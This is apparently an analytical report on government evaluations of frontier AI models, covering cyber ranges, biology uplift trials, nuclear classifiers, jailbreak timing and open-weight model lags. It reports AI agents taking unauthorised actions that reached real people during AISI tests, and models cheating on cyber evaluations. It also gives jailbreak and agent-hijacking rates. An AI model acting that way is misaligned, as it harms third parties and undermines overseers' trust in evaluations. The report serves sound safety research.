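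However, Epoch AI did not reach this conclusion independently. Its index includes AISI's puzzles and ranges, with many scores read off AISI's published graphs, and the ranges were among the tests on which Mythos Preview improved most. Other large gains came from tests that AISI did not run, so the conclusion would probably hold without AISI's data. Some of those scores, though, came from Anthropic or from companies it had given the model to. Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, so ordinary outsiders could not have tested it.

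Mythos Preview had an early version and a much stronger one, which partners received on 7 April. Epoch AI treats AISI's newer checkpoint as the stronger version. If that is right, the three successes in ten that AISI announced on 13 April came from a weaker model than the one partners were already using. All pre-deployment testing carries this risk, because the developer can keep improving a model after the tester receives it. AISI updated its results about a month later by testing the newer version.

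The public evidence also covered whether Mythos Preview was an advance in finding software flaws, as distinct from writing exploits for known ones, which AISI's ranges did not. Epoch AI concluded that it was a large advance in writing exploits, but perhaps not in finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so the rise may reflect spending as much as ability. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, found one minor flaw using Mythos Preview.

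The closest comparison for GPT-6 Astra comes from Irregular, a private company. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported in September that the model succeeded in 59% of Irregular's long attack scenarios, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Irregular's hard problems in real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 17% to 39%. These gains are large, but much smaller than the change from none to all on Zero Energy.

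All-or-nothing scoring explains part of the difference. Suppose an attack needs ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time. It completes the attack in about 0.6% of attempts, so a dozen attempts will probably all fail. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes the attack in about 82% of attempts. The older model would also score zero if there were a single obstacle it could never pass. Anyone who uses the Zero Energy result in a risk model should therefore not treat it as a general rise in attack success from 0% to 100%.

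### Whether outsiders could have found it, and when

An outsider could not easily have repeated the Zero Energy test on the public version of either Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test that takes many hours would run into refusals long before the end. Users can apply for wider access to GPT-6.2 Astra but must pass an additional security check.

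Computing for twelve runs at the median cost comes to only about $2,000. The harder requirements were five months of building and permission to use a model with its safeguards off. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a private evaluator with the same permission could have done the work. The institute's advantage was its access to the model, which other kinds of organisation can also get.

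The delay before publication varied:

- Mythos Preview: AISI (2026) published its first results on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model.
- GPT-6 Astra: a Cabinet Office spokesperson said on 9 September that AISI had tested it the week before, ahead of its public release, as LBC reported in *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Zero Energy result followed almost three months later, but AISI may have run that particular test much later than its first ones.
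- GPT-6.2 Astra: AISI tested a version from before the release, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI released the model about two weeks before AISI published.

If AISI finished its runs on GPT-6.2 Astra before the release, companies waited at least two weeks for a warning that the government already had. TRT Haber reports that AISI gave the findings to the prime minister before it published them. Two weeks is not long to check a technical report and agree advice with the NCSC, but it is a long wait for defenders, whom the NCSC advises to repair flaws within hours.

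The gain in time for people outside government was therefore modest. AISI's report on Mythos Preview came 59 days before Epoch AI's index, part of which came from AISI. No public test of the same kind exists for Zero Energy, so it is unknown when outsiders would have reached the result without AISI.

### Agents on the live internet, and tests without it

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. In ten of those runs, agents took actions that AISI had not authorised, some of which reached real people and organisations on the internet. The models had internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers were off, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI found no resulting harm. It disclosed the incident itself and on 1 October described changes to the security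 of its tests.

AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This makes the test safer, but a model may do worse in it than it would in an attacker's hands. A real attacker can look up manuals, download published tools and read about newly discovered flaws, while a model without internet access has only its training and the tools on its starting machine.

On the other hand, removing internet access prevents some kinds of cheating. In July, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a solution online, or reaches the system that scores it, can get a high mark without the skill the test is meant to measure. Testing without internet access could therefore understate a model's skill or measure it more accurately.

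The comparison between the three OpenAI models is still sound, because all three worked under the same conditions. Comparisons over time are harder, because if AISI puts results with and without internet access on the same graph, a real improvement may look smaller than it was. Rerunning a few older models offline would show how much internet access matters.

Pausing tests to make them safe leaves a gap in the record. If the best model's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about a third during a two-month pause, and an institute that then resumes testing cannot tell whether the improvement came steadily or in one jump. If a developer releases a model during the pause, the institute cannot test it before release. Any halt in AISI's work was either short or partial, since AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra about five weeks after the July runs.

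### From test result to government advice

The NCSC published a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, alongside the Zero Energy results. He told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, fix flaws within hours, watch continuously for intruders, and take offline any old system they cannot update or monitor.

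Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The test changed its urgency more than its content, and the NCSC could have recommended every one of these measures without access to an unreleased model. But the deadline depended on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best models by a few months, which led Haigh to expect open-weight models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

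He cautioned that the test was not evidence that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

From this he concluded that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some proportion of British company networks without human help, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. This is the closest thing to a risk estimate in the published material. Help Net Security quotes no percentage for either the likelihood or the proportion, so a reader could take the statement to mean a 55% chance that 1% of networks are vulnerable, or a 90% chance that 40% are. The statement also covers only what the models could do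 if someone used them in this way, not how many people will try.

Still, the statement is more informative than a test score because it combines two kinds of inside knowledge. AISI knew what the models could do with their safeguards off, and the NCSC knew how well British organisations defend themselves. Public risk models had little of the second kind. If the NCSC published even rough figures for how many companies have a security team or update their software within a week, outsiders could apply the Zero Energy result to them.

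*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is dated 30 November, the day before the cyber results came out. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter and quoted it to a committee of MPs that day.

The letter's central warning was more about control of AI than about misuse. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The passages in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* give no probability or date. "Could" might mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and a government might reasonably respond to those very differently.

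The warning nevertheless led Burnham to announce a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and to promise to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He said the world was at a tipping point, a firmer claim than the letter's wording supports. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* did include AISI's reservation that it was not certain.

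Burnham also told the committee that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. Better detection could account for some of that rise. If outsiders had the monthly counts and the rules for classing an attack as AI-assisted, they could begin to estimate the number of attempts, which cyber ranges cannot measure.

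## Tests for biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, and of safeguards

Testers can watch a model carry out a whole cyberattack on a cyber range, but they cannot run an equivalent test for a biological weapon. So they measure parts of the work: what a model knows, whether it can write usable laboratory instructions, and how far beginners get in the laboratory with its help, using harmless materials. These results help estimate the added chance of success in the risk formula. The institutes publish less of their biological work than of their cyber results because nobody can fix a pathogen the way a company fixes a software flaw.

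### AISI's results in biology and chemistry

Most of what UK AISI has released is in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. To test knowledge, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. People with PhDs or similar professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the biologists. AISI gives this lead as a proportion of the experts' score, so the models scored about 61%.

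Models lead experts by more in troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment has failed. Experts scored 44% on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models scored about 83%. Another set of questions includes photographs, because a beginner may not know how to describe a contaminated dish. Models overtook experts on those questions in mid-2025.

AISI also asks models to write complete protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for dual-use procedures, those used in both ordinary research and weapons work. An automated judge marks each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means at least one essential part is missing. AISI checked the marking by trying selected protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. The models were weaker at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the right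 DNA sequences online but struggled to put them in the right order.

One published result comes close to measuring uplift. AISI asked non-experts to write protocols for viral recovery, the step that produces live virus from genetic material. Those using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI does not report either group's success rate alongside this ratio, and a risk model needs those rates. The same ratio could mean that AI raised the success rate from 20% to 54%, a gain of 34 percentage points, or from 2% to about 9%, a gain of seven points.

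In two sentences on laboratory evidence, AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't give the number of participants, success rates or a comparison group, though it hopes to release more.

AISI is open about some of what it leaves out. The Trends Report omits the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. AISI also compares models with the risk thresholds that developers set for themselves, but the report gives no verdict on any named model. In its research agenda, AISI lists six areas of risk and says the document will not cover the details of one, dual-use science.

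According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's findings inform its day-to-day dealings with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, and help companies decide how to release their models. A developer or a minister may therefore know the success rates from the laboratory studies, while an outside modeller has only AISI's statement that novices "can succeed".

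### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict its results. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

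Participants came to the laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks. The five tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials:

1. measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
2. growing human cells without contaminating them
3. assembling two plasmids from DNA fragments
4. producing a harmless virus in the cells
5. measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

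Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to pick materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample had come from.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be success at all three central tasks (the cells, the plasmids and the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no benefit from AI on its main measure.

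The trial was too small to show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few participants in either group succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The raw counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about ten percentage points in the success rate with AI to a rise of about seven.

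Risk modellers can still use that upper limit. The main scenario from the Centre for the Governance of AI, described earlier, assumed a gain of ten points among science and engineering undergraduates. The trial gives no sign that mid-2025 models had an effect that large within eight weeks, although its participants and tasks differed from the scenario's.

Other measures looked better for AI. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

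After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The model's estimate for the whole sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the single-task figure across the three central tasks would wrongly give 2.9.

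Records of participants' actions help explain the small effect. On the plasmid task, the AI group placed its first orders sooner but got them right no more often, because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because videos show hand movements that text cannot. People in the AI group thought the models were less useful at the end of the trial than they had near the beginning, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

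Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, as a real attacker would. But eight weeks is a short time for someone determined, and a person with some training might get more out of the same models. The models are also now well over a year old.

The study was public but not wholly independent of the companies. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build frontier models. The forum had a representative on the advisory board that assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication, and staff from six AI companies helped with design and operations. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome beforehand, which makes it hard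 to hide an unwelcome result.

### Whether the two kinds of evidence agree

A second public study, *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks*, tested novices at a computer instead of a laboratory bench. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, on problems that could take up to 13 hours. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had only the internet. But models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

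| Evidence | What people did | Advantage with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Wrote protocols for viral recovery | 4.7 times the odds of success (2.8–7.9) |
| *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* | Solved biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Did a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times the success rate (0.74–2.62) |
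| UK AISI, internal studies | Did hard laboratory tasks | No figure |

On written work, the inside and outside studies both found a large advantage, with intervals well above 1. The near match between 4.7 and 4.16 is partly a coincidence, because the same improvement produces a larger ratio of odds than of success rates. In the example above, where success rose from 20% to 54%, the odds increased by a factor of 4.7 but the success rate by a factor of only 2.7.

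An outsider cannot tell whether AISI's laboratory results agree with those of the public trial in Massachusetts. AISI states that novices can succeed at hard tasks with a language model. That was also true in the trial, where most of the AI group grew their cells successfully, but so did most of the internet group. AISI may have found the same pattern, or its internet group may have mostly failed, in which case it knows of a much larger uplift than anyone has published. Publishing the success rates of AISI's two groups would settle the question, and it is hard to see how those rates would help an attacker who did not know the tasks.

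AISI also found that participants who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues looked for the same relationship in the cell task and found no clear one, but their interval was wide enough to allow for one. Even if the pattern is real, the model may not have caused the success, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

Alex Anwyl-Irvine is a member of the trial's advisory board, and UK AISI lists an author with the same name for the Trends Report. If they are the same person, AISI had a good opportunity to compare its laboratory results with the public ones before anyone else could.

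The case for private tests has grown stronger as public tests have aged. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information about new abilities, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that should matter most for real risks. A risk model built on public data could therefore miss those gains if it relies on an average score. AISI can write harder questions and keep them secret, but outsiders learn from this only if it publishes the scores.

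### A chemistry benchmark made with CAISI

Most American public evidence on chemistry comes from DualChem, a test that Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October 2026. Experts chose its 600 questions and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. Someone might ask about a process that would make either a useful or a harmful substance, so a model cannot simply refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

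Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as dual-use. Scale expected them to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship. Models and human experts also differed considerably in how serious they judged the questions to be.

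Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice. The scores do not measure this directly. A model that is right two times in three may greatly help a chemist who can recognize the wrong answers, but may lead a beginner into a failed experiment. In the Massachusetts trial, for example, wrong advice about DNA fragments held participants back. Measuring uplift would require comparing how people answer DualChem questions with and without a model or, better still, how they perform in a laboratory.

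Scale built the test under a research agreement announced in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale keeps the questions private but published the overall results. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that analysing the results and making policy was the government's job. Outsiders therefore know roughly how well models answer dual-use chemistry questions, but not how CAISI interprets the results or how worried it is.

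DualChem is consistent with AISI's chemistry results but does little to confirm them. AISI compared models with human experts on its own questions, while Scale's published figures include no such comparison, so the highest score of 67% might be far above or far below what a chemist would get.

### Nuclear tests with classified knowledge

Biologists outside government can judge many of a model's answers because much of the relevant science is published in journals. Nuclear weapon design, however, is largely secret. If a model pieced together something classified, neither its developer nor an academic physicist without clearance could say for certain whether it was right. Testing for nuclear misuse therefore requires classified knowledge of the weapons as well as access to the model.

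The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 for ways people could misuse it, for instance to develop weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The work was due to continue until February 2025 with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings.

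The public eventually heard about a safeguard. During a year of tests, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear matters might be dangerous, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic used the list to build a classifier to separate harmless conversations, such as a student's questions about reactors, from concerning ones, such as an attempt to learn how to build a bomb.

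The NNSA could not show Anthropic classified material, and Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the company therefore invented test conversations, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA. The agency checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. This let the NNSA use classified knowledge to help improve a commercial product without releasing that knowledge outside the government.

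FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reported that the classifier was 96% accurate on more than 300 invented prompts but could flag innocent conversations. A test this small cannot show how often that would happen in practice. Even if 150 of the prompts were harmless and the classifier flagged none of them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 2%, which would mean 20,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear science. Genuine attempts to build a bomb are presumably very rare, so nearly all the flagged conversations might be innocent.

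Evidence from real use would help more. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company has applied the classifier to Claude's traffic and that early data suggest it works well on real conversations. Axios reported that the classifier was first used on a limited share of traffic. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it and benefit from the NNSA's knowledge.

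The arrangement looks like a sensible way to reduce risk, but it gives outsiders very little help in estimating that risk. They learn something about how well one safeguard detects dangerous questions, but not whether Claude would have given useful answers without it. Those answers might have contained only what a library could supply, in which case the classifier hardly changes the risk, or they might have come close to a classified design. The NNSA is one of the few bodies that could determine which is true, and secrecy law gives it strong reasons not to disclose the answer. Even a full answer would cover only part of the problem, because a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply.

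### How long safeguards hold

The risk formula includes the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. Testers usually measure this share by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting the refusals, as OpenAI did to get the GPT-6 Astra refusal rate mentioned earlier. That rate covers one batch of attempts, but a real attacker who fails can try something else the next day.

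AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request to the same model. It has found one for every system it has tested. It tested safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in about ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but the second required a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort. Companies defend against biological misuse more heavily than almost anything else.

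Hours of effort can be turned into a share of attackers with a simple model. If the average time to find an attack is τ hours, and success is equally likely at any moment, then an attacker who is willing to spend t hours succeeds with probability:

P = 1 − e^(−t ÷ τ)

The table treats AISI's two results as averages and adds an invented third case, in which a less skilled person takes ten times as long as the expert did with the second model.

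| Average time to find an attack | Gives up after 1 hour | Gives up after 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 7 hours | 13% | 99.7% |
| 70 hours | 1.4% | 44% |

On these assumptions, the stronger safeguards stop most people who give up after an hour but almost no experts who can spend a week trying. How much they reduce the risk therefore depends on who the attackers are. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, which would make the safeguards most useful against the people who most need a model's help. But if anyone publishes a working attack, the time everyone else needs falls close to zero until the developer blocks it.

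Outsiders would struggle to obtain such figures. They would need specialists who can spend days on one model, and the developer may ban their accounts before they finish. They would also need a baseline for comparison, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give poor or evasive answers. AISI therefore counts an attack as successful only if the information it yields is about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. An institute that has a version of the model without safeguards can make this comparison directly, and can test the model before release, when outsiders cannot.

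Part of the fortyfold increase over six months, though, could reflect a more careful developer rather than progress over time. AISI does not name the two models, so they may come from different companies. It says that models released at about the same time differ greatly, with some giving way to simple, widely available attacks and others taking specialists many hours to break. The figures also come from only one search on each model, and luck plays a large part in how long a search takes.

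A modeller cannot apply the seven-hour figure to other kinds of misuse. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, sometimes on the same model, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mainly on how much work a company had put into them. Data from a public competition support this, since models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. Public data can therefore show that newer, more capable models are not necessarily better protected.

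AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models give hospitals, laboratories and governments time to prepare for misuse. It does not claim that safeguards will prevent misuse altogether, because building a model with any given ability gets cheaper every year, and some of those models will be poorly protected. How useful the time is depends on whether those who must prepare know that it has begun.

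### Findings that reach the public through developers

The public often learns what an institute found from developers. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of the access they had given to CAISI and AISI and of weaknesses they had fixed as a result. Anthropic's account, described earlier, concerned attacks on its classifiers.

Such accounts are a reasonable way to publish a weakness once it no longer works, but they are less useful for estimating risk. A modeller would want to know how many hours the attack took before and after the repair.

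System cards have varied in their reporting of this information, even between the two models that the institutes tested together in 2024, although the cards appear with the model and follow a fairly regular form. The table compares these cases with the later work on safeguards and the nuclear tests.

| Tests | What the developer published | What the government body published |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | A mention of the joint test in the system card | A full joint report, without the British biology results |
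| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | A statement in the system card that it left the institutes' results out | A full joint report, again without the British biology results and with nothing on safeguards |
| Safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | A general account of the weaknesses and repairs, in Anthropic's words | Pooled safeguard results that name no models |
| NNSA tests of Claude, 2024–2025 | A description of the classifier and its accuracy | Nothing identified on what the unprotected model knew |

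In 2024 the two channels worked tolerably well together for ordinary cyber and software scores, because the institutes published their own results and readers did not have to rely on the company. AISI's biology findings appeared in neither channel. The Trends Report gave biology results a year later, but readers could not match them to either model.

A system card could include more detail about an institute's tests without creating a hazard. It could give the institute's summary in its own words, state which version of the model was tested and with which safeguards, and report how many hours an attack took without describing the attack. For laboratory studies, it could give the number of participants and the success rate in each group. Developers already publish far more detailed results from their own tests. The institute would still have to agree that the figures were safe to release,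 and the developer would have to accept publishing a statement at launch that might be unfavourable.

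## Government reports on open-weight models, made without special access

An institute can download an open-weight model, test it on its own computers and publish the results without the developer's permission. If its reports on these models are better than those of outsiders, the likely reasons are its specialist staff, money and private tests, rather than confidential access. CAISI and AISI have published several reports on Chinese open-weight models since September 2025. These reports don't fully exclude the effect of confidential access, because both institutes compare the Chinese models with closed American ones, to which they have some privileged access.

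### The first reports on DeepSeek and Kimi

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first report, from September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and federal agencies.

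The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

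The jailbreak result matters less for misuse than it seems from the numbers, because anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away. Any determined user of an open-weight model can therefore get close to 100% of attempts past its safeguards. The hijacking result instead concerns harm to people who use DeepSeek's models for honest work.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, who builds open models, objected to this framing in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He pointed out that CAISI had found no malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. He took his data from CAISI's report, so he disputed the motive and the conclusions more than the measurements.

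Scores that CAISI published in December 2025 support part of his objection, because much of the American lead was a lead of closed models over open ones. The scores accompanied a report on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and covered eight public or CAISI-built benchmarks. GPT-5, a closed model, solved 73.5% of the Cybench tasks, and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%. But gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, scored below V3.1 on six of the eight benchmarks and above it only on the two cyber ones.

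CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking a modest improvement on V3.1. That description fits the results on Cybench, where the two models tied, but on CVE-Bench, the other cyber test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

### What private tests added for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own results put its next major model, V4 Pro, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Six of the nine benchmarks show where the disagreement came from:

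| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes, built by CAISI | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | No, built by CAISI | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
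| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |

CAISI combined the nine benchmarks with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The method gives each model a single ability score, which hides how uneven V4 Pro's results were. It beat Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks and lost to it by 14 to 17 points on three others.

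The science and mathematics scores alone would have supported DeepSeek's claim. CAISI got a different answer by choosing better tests, and it did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. It had fixed the list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the benchmarks that made DeepSeek look bad. Epoch AI used similar date arithmetic on public scores when it estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. Any such estimate depends on which public tests are included.

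Training on leaked answers may explain some of V4 Pro's better results on public tests, but probably not all. V4 Pro did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is also public, though CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. V4 Pro may simply be worse at long tasks with software tools than at exam questions.

The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on.

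### How AISI measured the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, turns the gap into time. AISI finds the leading closed model with about the same score as the open one and subtracts the release dates:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model

For the main comparison, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 of its narrow cyber tasks, under its usual token limit. Eighteen of the tasks were at the technical non-expert level, and eight would need an expert with at least ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network.

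| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own results | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
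| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's headline figure was 4 to 7 months for both models, down from 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of models from most of 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 but not V4 Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

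The most reassuring feature of the table is that both institutes matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 in cyber, using different tests.

A shorter lag does not necessarily mean that open models have come closer to the frontier in ability. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks about 31% as long as the frontier can, and a model 5.5 months behind about 44%. But if the frontier's time horizon was doubling only every eight months in 2025, as AISI first estimated, the earlier eight-month lag corresponds to 50%. In that case, open models would have slipped from 50% to 44% of the frontier's time horizon even though their lag in months got shorter.

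The lag in months matters to defenders because it is roughly how long they have before an ability becomes available without safeguards. Adding 4 to 7 months to GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 gives January to April 2027, which is consistent with the NCSC's expectation of similar open-weight models during that year. But AISI warned against this kind of extrapolation, because its matches all involved models from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and open models may take longer to copy a jump than to follow a steady trend.

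### The closed side of the comparison

AISI did not state which versions of the closed models it used. CAISI stated that, in the capability tests for its GLM-5.2 report, it ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. These safeguards are controls around a model, such as classifiers. CAISI left in place the refusals that each model had learned in training. GPT-5.5 had almost the same cyber score in the May report on V4 Pro, so CAISI probably used the same kind of access there.

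An outsider testing the public versions would see some tasks blocked and could calculate a shorter lag. Suppose an open model solves 50% of a set of cyber tasks. One closed model, released four months before the open model, solves 50% without its classifiers and 40% with them. Another, released one month before the open model, solves 60% without its classifiers and 50% with them. The lag is four months with the classifiers off and one month with them on.

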